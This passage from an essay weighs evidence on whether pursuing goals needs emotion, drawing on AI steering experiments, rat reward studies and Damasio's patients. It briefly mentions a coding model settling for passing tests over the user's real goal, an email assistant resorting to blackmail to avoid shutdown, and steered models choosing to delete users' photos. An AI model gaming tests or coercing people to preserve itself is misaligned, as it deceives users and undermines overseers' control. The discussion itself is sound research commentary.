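Emotion directions might only represent general knowledge about emotions. In the preprint *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) looked for something that functions more like a state of the model's own. They compared sentences about physical, psychological, social, moral and cognitive pain with sentences about fear, anger, bad events, harmless bodily sensations and neutral matters. In all 25 open-weight models they tested, from five families, they found a direction that separated the pain sentences from the others.

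The pain direction became more active when a user insulted the model, dismissed its work or tried to make it doubt itself, and less active when the user described their own suffering. Fear and negative emotion showed the opposite pattern. When the researchers added the pain direction while a model completed a dull sentence about putting receipts in a drawer, the model began to write about being worthless and a failure.

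The researchers first trained models from the Qwen 2.5 family to stop answering that an AI has no feelings. They then gave steered versions of these models two buttons to choose between. The figures show how often the 32-billion-parameter model chose the destructive button. The model's "weights" are the numbers that make up its network.

| Choice | No steering | Random direction | Fear | Sadness | Pain |
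|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the user's photos, or do nothing | 0% | 13% | 3% | 59% | 75% |
| Delete the user's photos, or turn on a lamp | 0% | 8% | 7% | 10% | 83% |
| Delete its own weights, or turn on a lamp | 1% | 15% | 15% | 36% | 88% |
| Delete the user's photos, or their spam | 0% | 19% | 16% | 61% | 94% |

In an interview with Nautilus, Berg described models that would delete pictures of a user's children to relieve their own distress. The third version of the preprint by Tagliabue and colleagues, from the end of October, no longer supports this account. Steered models chose the button to delete the photos more often when it offered no relief (75%) than when it did (55%). When relief had no downside, steered models chose it 56% of the time, compared with 86% for unsteered models. An independent replication reached the same conclusion.

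Animals in pain usually work to end it, and these models didn't, so by the ordinary test the direction doesn't function as pain. Tagliabue and colleagues suggest that the models' behaviour might resemble the passivity of animals that can't escape, or that steering might overload the model's decision-making. Their control experiment fits the second explanation better. When they asked which button would be better to press and which would be worse, the steered model named the harmful button in answer to both questions on 52% of prompts, though it could still answer factual questions as well as before. The direction also didn't have this effect without steering, since the model chose the harmful button in none of 560 trials after conversations full of insults.

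Marcus was among the sceptics when the preprint appeared. Ferrara (2026) raised more detailed doubts in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*. He injected the same direction into three models and asked them what had changed. The largest never named pain in 2,880 steered trials, even though a simple classifier reading the network's activity could tell pain from sadness almost perfectly. The state still made the model delete photos. Ferrara's measurements also only partly supported the idea that the direction concerns harm to the model itself, agreeing with it in some early and middle layers and contradicting it in the late ones.

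Neither failing to report a state nor writing about worthlessness proves whether a model feels anything. The models' behaviour is more relevant to whether pursuing goals requires emotion. Unsteered models avoided destructive choices almost perfectly, and strengthening the pain-like state made them worse at this.

### Emotion modules built on purpose

Other engineers have added emotion deliberately, which allows a direct comparison with systems that lack it. In the survey by Li and colleagues, a memory system that tagged its contents with emotions scored 51.1% on the EmotiW recordings, against 46.1% without the tags, and 89.3% against 80.0% on another set. But EmotiW is a benchmark for recognising people's emotions, so it isn't surprising that information about emotion helped. In another comparison, a robot with emotional states planned paths that differed in speed and completion time from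 those of a robot without them, but this doesn't show that the emotional states were a benefit. When a robot apologised and showed emotion during an assembly task, people found it more personable, but the work took significantly longer.

*Emotional Preferences as Goal-Priority Regulation* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) treats emotion as a way to set priorities among goals. Its agent explores a small grid world while balancing achievement, energy and safety. One network has learned how to act under any given set of priorities. A second network sets those priorities based on the situation, and it learns only from how well the agent does at a higher goal such as survival. In a simplified version with two objectives, suppose exploring is worth 10 for achievement and −4 for energy, while recharging is worth 0 and 6. With weights of 0.8 on achievement and 0.2 on energy, exploring scores 7.2 and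 recharging 1.2. If the battery runs low and the weights become 0.3 and 0.7, exploring scores 0.2 and recharging 4.2, so the agent goes back to recharge.

This agent did better than agents with fixed priorities or handwritten rules for changing them. Liu and colleagues call the changing priorities emotional preferences, though they don't claim that the agent feels anything. Mathematically, the second network can at best equal the ideal unrestricted policy, because it can only choose among behaviours that the first has learned.

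In *Architectural Roles of Affect and How to Evaluate Them in Artificial Agents*, the computer scientist Matthias Scheutz challenges his field to explain why anyone would add a vaguely defined affect mechanism to an agent when a good algorithm for the problem, perhaps the best possible one, already exists. His answer is to judge agents by their performance divided by the resources needed to run them. A chess program that searches thoroughly may beat one that moves on something like frustration or pleasure, but it also does far more computation.

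He gives the example of a robot that asks for directions in a noisy room, without knowing that the noise spoils its speech recognition. Its negative mood, N, starts at 0 and rises with each failure:

new N = N + (1 − N) × s

Here s sets how strongly a failure affects the mood. With no positive mood, the robot values another attempt at

u = (1 − N²) × p × b − c

where p is its initial estimate of the chance of success, b the benefit and c the cost. Suppose s is 0.4, p is 0.5, b is 10 and c is 3, and ignore the slow fading of moods. For comparison, a second robot has no mood and just counts. It starts as if it had seen one success and one failure, and recalculates p after each attempt.

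| Failures so far | N | Value of asking again, by mood | p, by counting | Value of asking again, by counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 1.20 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.64 | −0.05 | 0.25 | −0.50 |

Both robots give up after two failures. The mood's one advantage is that a single number can serve every task. Scheutz acknowledges that this is also a weakness, because failing at an unrelated task lowers the robot's estimate of how likely it is to succeed when asking for directions. He calls such mechanisms a "better-than-nothing stand-in" for accurate records.

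He also reports years of simulations in which agents had to find food and avoid danger. Hunger-like and fear-like controls tended to evolve, but anger-like ones didn't. Agents that made simple plans didn't do well enough to justify the extra resources planning used. This is decent evidence that affect-like signals that need few resources can work better than planning when computation uses a lot of resources and the world is simple. But a hunger-like control here is a sensor that increases the agent's pull towards food as its energy drops, and calling that affect assumes a functional definition.

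### Whether the goals are the agent's own

Someone who thinks pursuing goals requires emotion can accept everything above and still deny that any of these machines is a counterexample. They can argue that the goals belong to people, who have feelings about them, and that the machine is an elaborate tool for carrying them out. MuZero plays to win because DeepMind specified what counts as winning. The coding agent writes a function because a user asked for one. The priorities in the grid world serve a goal that the designers chose.

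Part of the objection is that the agent's goals come from someone else, but the same reasoning would rule out clear cases of human goal pursuit. A paralegal searching for a missing deed got the goal from her employer. She may not care about the deed, yet she is pursuing the goal if she adjusts her search when the first archive is closed. The coding agent does the same when its first function is too slow. The paralegal may need some feeling of her own, perhaps about her salary, to do this, but that wouldn't be a reason to deny that her search is goal pursuit.

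Users also don't supply all of the agent's goals. Someone who asks for a function that adds up lists doesn't want one that fails on most lists, so when Claude settles for passing the tests, it has replaced the user's goal with a different one. The email assistant that resorted to blackmail was trying to prevent its own shutdown, though no user had asked it to. These goals might come from training, or from stories in which cornered characters behave like that. The second possibility suggests a better version of the objection. A language model learns what is worth doing largely from people who had feelings, so perhaps it can do without affect only because those people had it.

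That may well be true of language models. The objection applies less to MuZero, which learned from its own games rather than human ones, though people still defined the score. The objection is also harder to defend if it means that goals must always start with something that feels, because natural selection feels nothing but gave animals their goals. In Scheutz's simulations, agents died without food, but he didn't program them to want it. Mutation and survival determined how the agents used their hunger-like signals, and in every run they came to use them to approach food.

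## Animal experiments that separate pleasure, drive and knowledge of outcomes

Scheutz could learn what a hunger-like signal did in his simulated agents by reading the program, but nobody can do that with a rat. A rat that runs to its food bowl may enjoy the food, be drawn to the bowl and know what is in it, and these nearly always occur together in ordinary life. Experimenters have separated them using drugs, nerve poisons, genetic engineering and very unpleasant drinks.

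### How researchers measure each one

To measure "liking", experimenters run a liquid into a rat's mouth through a tube and count its movements. Rats stick out their tongues and lick their paws at sugar water, and they gape and shake their heads at something bitter or extremely salty. The rat doesn't have to go and get the liquid, so its reaction doesn't depend on how hard it would work for a drink.

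Researchers measure "wanting" by whether an animal approaches a reward and how hard it works to get it. An experimenter might play a tone that has always come before sugar water, then count how often a rat visits the place where the sugar water arrives and check whether it presses a lever faster. Psychologists call the tone Pavlovian because it predicts sugar water whatever the rat does, and they call the lever press instrumental because it produces an outcome.

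Effort alone can't show whether the rat knows what it is working for. For that, researchers use outcome devaluation:

1. A hungry rat learns that pressing a lever delivers food pellets.
2. Away from the lever, the experimenter lets the rat eat pellets until it is full.
3. The rat goes back to the lever, which no longer delivers anything.
4. The experimenter counts the presses and compares them with those of rats that haven't eaten their fill of pellets.

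Suppose a press delivers a pellet half the time, and a pellet is worth 10 to a hungry rat. Pressing is then worth 0.5 × 10 = 5. After the meal a pellet is worth nothing, so a rat that looks ahead calculates 0.5 × 0 = 0 and has no reason to press. A rat that relies on a stored value starts the test with 5. At a learning rate of 0.1, each unrewarded press lowers that value by a tenth, to 4.5 after one press and about 1.7 after ten. The early presses therefore best distinguish the two strategies. The lever has to be disconnected because otherwise the rat could learn during the test that pressing now produced food it didn't want.

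Rats usually pass this test early in training and fail it after much practice, when pressing has become a habit. In *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025), Rolls builds on this contrast to argue that emotion is strongly involved while a goal controls the action and much less involved once a habit has formed. This reverses the common view that impulses are emotional and plans are not. But Rolls defines emotions as states that rewards and punishers produce, so a rat working for a reward has them almost by definition. His observation that habits come with few bodily signs of emotion, such as a raised heart rate, is more informative, but it doesn't show that a rat without those signs would stop pursuing its goals.

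### Rats that "like" food but don't seek it

The psychologist Roy Wise proposed that blocking dopamine takes the pleasure out of food, sex and drugs, but he later gave up the idea. Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, reported some of the strongest evidence against it. They used a nerve poison to destroy up to 99% of the dopamine in two regions of rats' brains, the nucleus accumbens and the neostriatum. Rats with this kind of damage can still walk, chew and swallow, at least under some conditions, but they typically stop eating and drinking, and starve even with food nearby unless someone feeds them.

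These rats responded normally to sugar and to bitter quinine, and they could learn to dislike a taste. Diazepam, a tranquilliser that makes tastes more pleasant to rats, had its usual effect on them. So a rat can show a normal pleasure reaction to food but make no effort to get it.

The evidence that these rats still had "liking" is firmer than any account of what they had lost. Berridge and Robinson think they had lost "wanting", and argue that trouble with movement can't explain the results. But dopamine is also crucial for controlling movement, and losing 99% of it probably disrupts several functions at once.

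These experiments also don't show how much such an animal can learn about where to find food. Robinson, Sandstrom and colleagues (2005), in *Distinguishing Whether Dopamine Regulates Liking, Wanting, and/or Learning About Rewards*, tested this on mice genetically engineered to lack dopamine. The mice had to learn where the food was in a T-shaped maze. Those given L-dopa, which the brain turns into dopamine, did about as well as ordinary mice. Others received caffeine, which made them active without restoring dopamine.

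Mice lacking dopamine learned where the food was while on caffeine. Berridge explains in a commentary, *Espresso reward learning, hold the dopamine* (2005), that the learning showed on a later day, when L-dopa restored their dopamine and they used what they had learned. Robinson and colleagues conclude that mice can like rewards and learn about them without dopamine, but need dopamine to seek them.

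In the planning loop, the mice's predictions worked but didn't lead to action. The experiment can't show whether the mice ranked the food highly but failed to act on the ranking, or no longer ranked it above staying put. A general lack of energy probably isn't the whole explanation, since caffeine made the mice active. The missing drive also doesn't seem to require dopamine everywhere in the brain. *Viral restoration of dopamine signaling to the dorsal striatum restores instrumental conditioning* reports that mice of this kind could again learn to work for a reward after researchers used a virus to restore dopamine signalling in one region.

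These results are good evidence that a rodent needs more than knowledge of where food is in order to pursue it. If urges count as affect, the rodent probably needs affect in the functional sense. But the fact that a mouse does nothing until its dopamine returns doesn't show that it must feel an urge before it can act.

### Learning what an outcome is worth by tasting it

The best animal evidence that affect is needed concerns how outcomes get their ranking. It comes from the psychologists Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine, who found that a rat often has to taste a food in a new bodily state before it changes how hard it will work for that food. They call this incentive learning. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, in *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, describes the classic experiment:

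1. Hungry rats learn to press a lever for sugar water and to pull a chain for food pellets.
2. On the test day, the rats are thirsty instead of hungry.
3. The experimenters disconnect the lever and the chain and count how often the rats use each.

The rats pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain, although a thirsty planner that knew what sugar water was worth to it would have favored the lever. Other rats were given sugar water and pellets from time to time before training, without having to do anything. Some were hungry at that stage and others thirsty, and only those that had been thirsty later pressed the lever much more than they pulled the chain.

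The rats evidently learned by drinking sugar water that it is especially good for a thirsty animal. Ordinary devaluation tests can hide the need for this experience, because a rat that fills up on pellets tastes them as its hunger fades and so can learn their new value before the test begins.

Dickinson and Balleine explain this with their hedonic interface theory. The part of the brain that plans represents what actions lead to, but it has no direct access to the body's needs. Those needs do, however, change how pleasant things taste. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* gives the examples of water, which is more rewarding to the thirsty, and seawater, which becomes pleasant to someone short of sodium. When a thirsty rat drinks sugar water, the pleasure sets the value that the planning part assigns to the drink in that state, and the rat can use this value the next time it is thirsty.

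Byrnes retells Dickinson's own experience of this. On holiday in Sicily, Dickinson ate watermelon in the afternoon, drank too much wine and was sick that evening. The next morning he was thirsty and set off to find more watermelon. He felt no nausea until he was close enough to see the fruit, and when he put some in his mouth he gagged. He had developed an aversion to watermelon overnight, but his plan for the morning was still based on the value it had before he was sick.

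If the theory is right, a planner gets its utilities from pleasure, and a rat that had never felt pleasure or anything like it would have trouble ranking outcomes. Dayan gives "liking" a much smaller role, which is to speed up learning. But the rats needed the pleasure only while they were learning. On the test day they got nothing to drink and worked for sugar water because of what they had learned earlier.

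The experiments also show that rats need to taste the drink, which is not quite the same as needing to enjoy it. A robot might be unable to tell how well a liquid cools its motor until some has run through its pipes. It would also have to try each liquid before ranking them, but nobody would take this as evidence that it feels pleasure. Dickinson and Balleine can reply that rats rank drinks by the pleasure they feel. That may be true, but it would be a claim about how rats are built and wouldn't show that pursuing goals requires pleasure in general.

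Previous experience also complicates the result. When other researchers repeated the experiment with weaker sugar water, thirsty rats preferred the lever without any extra stage, and Dickinson and Balleine got the same result with the weaker solution. They suggest that it tasted much like plain water, which the rats had often drunk when thirsty, so they already knew what it was worth. This is plausible, but it means that a rat that seems to know the value of something without tasting it may have learned that value from something similar.

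### Goal values without the pull of cues

Dickinson and Balleine's theory separates the value that a rat learns by tasting food from the motivation that a cue triggers. In *Differential dependence of Pavlovian incentive motivation and instrumental incentive learning processes*, Wassum, Ostlund and colleagues (2011) used flupenthixol, a drug that blocks dopamine receptors, to test whether both depend on dopamine.

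In the first experiment, 16 rats learned that a sound predicted sugar water and, separately, that pressing a lever produced it. When the rats heard the sound after an injection of salt water, they visited the sugar-water tray and pressed the lever more often. After an injection of flupenthixol, the sound had neither effect.

In the second experiment, different rats learned to work for sugar water after three hours without food. The experimenters then gave them free sugar water after 23 hours without food, which was new to them. Half the rats were on flupenthixol during this test. The extra hunger made the rats lick faster, a sign that the sugar water tasted better, and the drug didn't change this. The extra hunger also made the undrugged rats visit the tray more often, but it had no such effect on the drugged rats.

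The next day, Wassum and colleagues measured how hard the rats worked for sugar water, while giving them neither the drug nor any sugar water. Rats that had tasted sugar water when very hungry worked harder, whether or not they had been on flupenthixol when they tasted it. The drug had blocked the rats' attraction to the tray but hadn't stopped them learning what the sugar water was worth.

Wassum and colleagues acknowledge that the drug may not have reached its full effect by the time of the test, so a stronger blockade might have affected licking too. The drug also made the rats less active in general, though it didn't reduce their visits to the tray when they were only mildly hungry. Because the final test took place without the drug, it shows that rats can learn a goal's value while their dopamine receptors are blocked, but not that they can act on that value during the blockade. Wassum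 and colleagues cite other studies in which lasting changes to dopamine left rats' lever pressing just as sensitive to a fall in a reward's value. Those studies come closer to showing that rats can act on a goal's value without normal dopamine function, though the rats' brains may have had time to compensate.

In earlier experiments, they found that learning a drink's new value depends on opioid signals in part of the amygdala. An animal can apparently enjoy a drink more than before without learning that it is now worth more. So even if pleasure carries the information about value, something else has to store it.

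### A taste that rats had only hated

The strongest evidence that an outcome's value can change without any tasting comes from Robinson and Berridge (2013), *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational “Wanting”*, which used a solution of table salt about three times as salty as the sea. (This is Mike Robinson; Terry Robinson worked with Berridge on the dopamine-depleted rats, and Siobhan Robinson on the mice.) Rats won't normally drink anything so salty, so the experimenters delivered it into their mouths through a tube.

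A metal lever came out of the wall with a sound just before each squirt of salt water. Pressing it neither produced nor prevented the salt. A second lever came out before squirts of sugar water, and a third was followed by nothing. The rats soon approached and nibbled the sugar lever. They turned away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

After at least 50 pairings, the experimenters injected the rats with two drugs that made their bodies react as if they were badly short of salt, a state they had never been in before. The next day, the salt lever came out without any salt water, and the rats went straight to it. They sniffed, grasped and nibbled it, and pushed it down more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their behaviour towards the other two levers didn't change, so the drugs hadn't just made them keener on levers in general.

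More than 80% of the rats also made "liking" movements, such as licking their paws, towards the end of the salt lever's appearances. When they later tasted the salt water, they made 40 times as many of these movements as on any earlier day. A few days later, when their salt levels were back to normal, the rats were much less attracted to the lever, although they hadn't tasted the strong salt water again.

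These rats had been disgusted by the only salt water they had tasted at that strength. They were nevertheless drawn to the lever at once, although a stored value learned from that experience would have kept them away. The brain must have combined what the lever predicted with what the body now needed. In separate rats, Robinson and Berridge measured Fos, a protein that nerve cells make after being active. In several reward-related regions, Fos rose most when rats both needed salt and saw the lever, and less when they only needed salt.

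The result is evidence against the idea that an animal has to enjoy an outcome before that outcome can attract it. Affect may still have played a part, since the lever itself drew "liking" reactions. But the rats approached within seconds of the lever's first appearance, and the "liking" reactions came near the end of its appearances, so the attraction probably began before the pleasure.

The result is also weaker evidence about planning than it looks. During training, the salt water went straight into the rat's mouth whatever the rat did. Nibbling the lever did not produce salt, so a planner with an accurate world model would have ignored it. The experiment therefore shows a rapid change in "wanting" rather than a rat choosing an action for its outcome.

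### How both results could be true

Thirsty rats had to taste sugar water to find out what it was worth to them, whereas salt-deprived rats acted at once as if they knew the worth of salt. Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, explain the difference by the kind of behaviour involved. Researchers had usually assumed that a Pavlovian cue works through a stored value. Dayan and Berridge argue that it can also work through a model, in which the lever brings to mind salt in particular and the state of the body determines how attractive salt is at that moment. Their proposal gives four combinations:

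| | With a model | With a stored value |
|---|---|---|
| Response to a cue | The salt lever attracts the rat as soon as it needs salt | The rat avoids the lever until new experience changes the value |
| Action that earns a reward | The rat works less for a food that has lost its value, but may have to taste it first | The rat goes on pressing out of habit |

They acknowledge that it is unclear how a model could predict that salt would be good. A planner normally looks up what an outcome was worth in the past, but these rats had only bad memories of strong salt, so the new value has to come from something other than memory.

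Byrnes thinks the drive for salt in a salt-deprived animal comes from an inherited circuit. In his account, the hypothalamus and brainstem contain many fixed rules, one of which amounts to "if the body is short of salt and salt is about to arrive, that's good". Because a lack of salt can kill an animal, evolution favored a built-in rule over trial and error. The circuit doesn't plan and has very little information about the future, so it depends on predictions from the parts of the brain that learn. Some of these predictions are specific, such as an expectation of tasting salt or of being sick. Another is a general estimate of how good things are going to be, much like a value function.

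Byrnes proposes that the specific predictions fade within a few seconds or a few intervening steps, while the general estimate reaches much further ahead. In the salt experiment, the lever came out for eight seconds and the salt arrived the moment it went back. The expectation of salt was therefore strong when the rat saw the lever, and the inherited rule could respond to it. In the sugar-water experiment, the rat had to press the lever, walk to the tray and open a flap before it could drink. By Byrnes's account, the rat's brain contained all the information it needed, but in parts that weren't exchanging it, and the idea of pressing didn't produce a strong enough expectation of drinking to set off the rule for thirst.

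This fits Dickinson's morning in Sicily, when nausea came only as he got near the fruit. It also fits what Balleine noticed in 1992. Rats that had learned to press a lever for food when hungry kept pressing it when full, but didn't open the flap of the food tray. Rats that had learned when full pressed slowly when hungry, but opened the flap often. In the same test, the rats pressed the lever according to the food's old value but opened the flap, which was one step from the food, according to its new value.

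Byrnes counts opening the flap as an action performed for its outcome, like pressing the lever, and concludes that delay matters more than the type of behaviour. But Wassum and colleagues treat visits to the food tray as a response to the pull of cues, and on that reading Balleine's finding supports Dayan and Berridge equally well. A more direct test would be to let rats press a lever that squirts strong salt water into their mouths at once, and then make them short of salt. If timing is what matters, they should start pressing immediately. If an action that earns something really does need tasting first, they shouldn't. (Getting them to press it during training would be difficult, since they hate the stuff.)

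Behaviour that closely tracks a need can look like planning without being guided by what the action produces. In some older experiments, rats that had learned to press a lever in a cage where they sometimes drank salt water pressed it more when they became short of salt. This seemed to show that they could plan to get salt without ever having tasted it while short of it. Dickinson and a colleague tested this in 1983. In Byrnes's simplified description, the cage had salt water behind one door and plain water behind another. For some rats, the lever opened the door to the salt water and the other door opened by itself. For the rest, it was the other way round. When the rats became short of salt, both groups pressed the lever equally often. Being in a cage where they had drunk salt water had apparently made them more active, and pressing the lever was an obvious thing to do.

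Byrnes acknowledges that salt and sugar water may work differently. The rats in the salt experiment had also probably been slightly short of salt earlier in their lives and had eaten slightly salty food, so they may have learned something relevant. He thinks this is less likely than an inherited rule.

Such a rule would be easy to write into an artificial agent. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* adds a measure of the body's distance from its ideal state to an ordinary learning program. In a simple model of this type, the reward is the amount by which an outcome reduces that distance:

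reward = distance before − distance after

Suppose the ideal salt level is 10 and a drink adds 3. If the level starts at 4, its distance from the ideal falls from 6 to 3, so the reward is 3. If it starts at 10, the distance rises from 0 to 3, so the reward is −3. Dopamine cells in rats show a similar reversal. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that a salty drink normally pushed the cells' activity below its resting level, but produced large peaks after the rats had lost sodium.

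A planner with this formula and a world model could work out the value of salt before ever tasting it. The formula fills the role that Dickinson and Balleine give to pleasure, so in principle a planner doesn't need pleasure to rank outcomes. Rats seem to use an inherited method for a few urgent needs and to learn the value of much of the rest by tasting.

### Why the rats' feelings remain unknown

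All these experiments measured movements or activity in nerve cells. A paw lick is good evidence that a taste has had a certain effect on a rat's brain, but concluding that the rat felt pleasure requires a further inference. Researchers who use these measures are usually careful to make this distinction. Berridge and Robinson say that reward need not be a conscious event. Anselme and Robinson (2015), in *"Wanting," "Liking," and Their Relation to Consciousness*, describe "wanting" and "liking" as basic processes that researchers believe work unconsciously in regions below the cortex.

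Uncertainty about what the rats felt affects both sides of the argument. Someone who thinks pursuit requires feeling can suppose that the rats at the salt lever felt a powerful craving. Dayan and Berridge argue that the lever became attractive in itself, and that the rats weren't just trying to relieve the distress of needing salt. But the rats may have felt neither the attraction nor the process that registers the need. The rats that starved beside their food may also have felt nothing, or they may have felt hungry but been unable to act on it.

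Dickinson and Balleine's theory also leaves open whether the pleasure is felt. It requires a signal that rises when a drink meets a need and that the planning part of the brain can store. Felt pleasure could be that signal, but the rats would have pressed the lever just as often if an unfelt signal had carried the same information. People, unlike rats, can report their pleasure, and Berridge and Robinson conclude from such reports that conscious pleasure persists in people who have taken dopamine blockers. This makes it more reasonable to expect that the rats' pleasure persisted too, if they felt any.

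## Patients with damaged emotional processing and the Iowa gambling task

Some people with brain damage say they feel much less than they used to. In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, an interview published by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025, the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever recalled reading about a man who had lost all emotion through a stroke or an accident. The man was still articulate, could solve little puzzles and did fine on tests, but he took hours to decide which socks to wear and made very bad financial decisions.

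Sutskever suggested, tentatively, that emotions are "some kind of a value function thing" that evolution built into people, and that people may need it to be effective in the world. He thought emotions were fairly simple, and that this might be why they still serve people well in a world so different from the one they evolved in. (Hunger, if it counts as an emotion, is an exception, since it misleads people who have plenty of food.)

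Later in the interview, he said that anything you can do with a value function you can do without one, "just more slowly". He was talking about training AI models, but if emotions are value functions, the same should be true of them. A man without emotions would then take a long time to choose his socks but still choose well. Slowness doesn't explain the man's bad financial decisions, unless he ran out of time to think them through. So either emotion does more for people than a value function does for a program, or the brain damage took away something besides emotion.

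### EVR and Elliot

Sutskever didn't name the man, but the story resembles that of EVR, a patient Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described in 1985. *Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex* (Schneider and Koenigs, 2017) summarises the case. EVR had been prudent and responsible until he had surgery for a brain tumour at 35. The surgery left him with damage on both sides of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the frontal lobes. He became too unreliable to keep a job, went bankrupt in an ill-advised business, got divorced and ended up living with his parents. Yet he did as well as other people, or better, on nearly every standard test of intelligence, language and attention.

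The patient called "Elliot" in *Descartes' Error* has much the same history and is almost certainly the same man. Damasio adds that the damage was worse on the right, where it extended deep into the frontal lobe. It spared the areas that control movement and language. At work, Elliot would start sorting a client's documents and then spend the whole day reading one of them, or spend an afternoon considering whether to sort them by date, size or relevance.

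Damasio expected the special tests for frontal damage to pick this up, but Elliot passed those too. Damasio's colleague Jeffrey Saver then gave him five tests of social reasoning:

- Elliot thought of as many ways out of awkward situations as other people did, such as how to placate a spouse after breaking her flowerpot.
- He was better than other people at considering consequences, for example when a bank teller hands over too much money.
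- He could explain how someone might reach a social goal, such as making friends in a new neighbourhood.
- He predicted how scenes in cartoons would turn out as well as anyone.
- His moral reasoning was at an advanced level.

After coming up with plenty of good options in one session, he smiled and said, "And after all this, I still wouldn't know what to do!"

As Damasio points out, only the moral test required a choice. Elliot could list actions and predict their results, so his trouble in the planning loop seems to have begun with ranking the options or acting on the ranking. Other patients with similar damage have trouble earlier in the loop. Schneider and Koenigs describe studies in which such patients thought of fewer workable solutions to everyday problems than healthy people did and had difficulty imagining future events. Their poor decisions may be partly due to poor predictions.

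Unlike the man Sutskever described, who felt nothing, Elliot still had emotions, though they had weakened. He recounted the ruin of his life without distress and said that subjects that used to move him no longer caused any reaction, good or bad. But he had a quiet sense of humour, occasionally flared up briefly in anger, and wanted to win when he played cards.

Measurements of sweating suggest a similarly partial loss. Emotional arousal makes the skin sweat slightly, which makes it conduct electricity better. When Damasio and his colleagues startled patients with frontal damage, or asked them to take a deep breath, the patients' skin responded normally. It didn't respond when they looked at disturbing pictures, though they could describe afterwards what was horrifying about the pictures. One patient said he knew the pictures ought to disturb him but that they didn't.

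### Gut feelings as a way of narrowing the options

Damasio connects his patients' flat feelings with their bad decisions through the somatic marker hypothesis ("soma" is Greek for body). It goes roughly like this:

1. Someone chooses an option, it turns out badly, and her body reacts unpleasantly.
2. Her ventromedial prefrontal cortex stores a link between that kind of option and that bodily reaction.
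3. When she considers a similar option later, the link brings the bodily reaction back.
4. Her brain registers the reaction, either as a conscious gut feeling or as a bias that she doesn't notice. This draws her attention to the danger, and she may reject the option at once.
5. She weighs the costs and benefits of whatever options remain.

Good outcomes leave markers too. Damasio thinks people put up with surgery or graduate school because the thought of the eventual benefit brings a good feeling that outweighs the unpleasant prospect. The brain can also behave as if the body had reacted when it hasn't. *Unconscious knowledge*, a survey of the subject, calls this the "as-if body loop" and says the brain bypasses the body this way more often than not.

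Markers could greatly reduce the number of paths a planner has to consider. With ten options at each of six steps, there are a million paths. If gut feelings ruled out eight of the ten options at each step, only 2⁶ = 64 paths would remain.

Damasio mostly claims that markers improve how well people decide. He writes that they "probably increase the accuracy and efficiency of the decision process", and he expects ordinary reasoning to continue after they have had their effect. But he also argues, more ambitiously, that choosing requires ranking, ranking requires criteria, and markers provide the criteria. That seems too strong even in Elliot's case, because he still preferred winning money to losing it.

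In Damasio's best-known example, he offered a patient with ventromedial damage two dates for his next appointment, a few days apart. For most of half an hour, the patient listed reasons for and against each, including other engagements and the possible weather. When the researchers told him to come on the second date, he said "That's fine" and left. Damasio thinks that a normal person would have felt how absurd and embarrassing this was and stopped. That may well be how people stop, but the patient lacked a rule for when to stop, which a programmer could supply in a line of code. Simon's "impatience" rule, for example, takes the best option so far when time runs out, and it doesn't require emotion.

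The same patient had driven to the laboratory on an icy road the day before. A driver ahead of him skidded on a patch of ice, braked in panic and went into a ditch. The patient drove calmly over the same patch a moment later. Damasio acknowledges that lacking a gut reaction was an enormous advantage here.

### Four decks of cards

Damasio's colleague Antoine Bechara devised what became the Iowa gambling task to measure the patients' bad judgment in a laboratory. The player gets a loan of $2,000 in play money and takes cards, one at a time, from any of four decks. Every card in decks A and B pays $100, and every card in C and D pays $50, but some cards also carry a penalty. The player can't take notes and doesn't know how the penalties work or that the game will end after 100 cards.

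Chiu, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data*, list the payoffs for the first ten cards of each deck. Someone who took cards from only one deck would have won or lost this much in total:

| Deck | After 2 cards | After 5 | After 8 | After 9 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $200 | $50 | $150 | $0 | −$250 |
| B | $200 | $500 | $800 | −$350 | −$250 |
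| C | $100 | $150 | $250 | $250 | $250 |
| D | $100 | $250 | $400 | $450 | $250 |

So A and B are bad decks that look good at first, especially B, whose one penalty is $1,250.

In Damasio's account, healthy players tried all the decks, favoured A and B for a while, and switched to C and D within about thirty cards. Patients with ventromedial damage took more and more cards from A and B and were bankrupt halfway through. Elliot played this way although he was trying to win, thought of himself as cautious, and could say at the end which decks were bad. After a penalty, the patients avoided the deck it came from, as healthy players did, but then went back to it.

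The task doesn't test only the ventromedial region. Schneider and Koenigs cite several studies in which damage higher up on the sides of the frontal lobes led to poor play, apparently because it weakened attention and planning in general. But a study of 344 patients linked poor play most strongly to ventromedial damage.

Bechara, Damasio and colleagues also measured sweating during the game. Both groups sweated more after winning or losing money. As the game went on, healthy players also began to sweat more just before taking a card from a bad deck, and this response grew. The patients never developed it. They still had some emotional reaction to outcomes but seemed to lack anticipatory emotion, such as the dental patient's dread.

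In a 1997 study, Bechara and colleagues interrupted the game to ask players what they knew about it. They reported that healthy players sweated when about to choose a bad deck, and began to avoid those decks, before they could say which ones were bad. They concluded that "nonconscious biases guide behavior before conscious knowledge does". If so, a feeling, or an unfelt bodily signal, guided the players' choices before conscious planning could.

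The sweating could also be a response to high stakes. The bad decks have the biggest wins and the biggest penalties, so players might sweat whether or not they have learned that those decks lose money.

### What players know about the decks

The psychologists Tiago Maia and James McClelland thought that the players in 1997 knew more than they had said. Bechara and colleagues had asked open-ended questions, such as what a player knew and felt about the game, which can get vague answers even from people who know a lot. In 2004, Maia and McClelland had 20 people answer those questions as they played and another 20 answer more precise ones. The second group rated each deck, explained their ratings, and estimated each deck's average result and how many losses to expect in ten cards.

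Players already knew which decks were better early in the game, at a stage when their answers to the original questions had suggested that they didn't, and their choices matched what they knew. The two groups played about equally well. Chiu and colleagues report that the groups took an average of 58.6 and 63.55 of their 100 cards from the good decks, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

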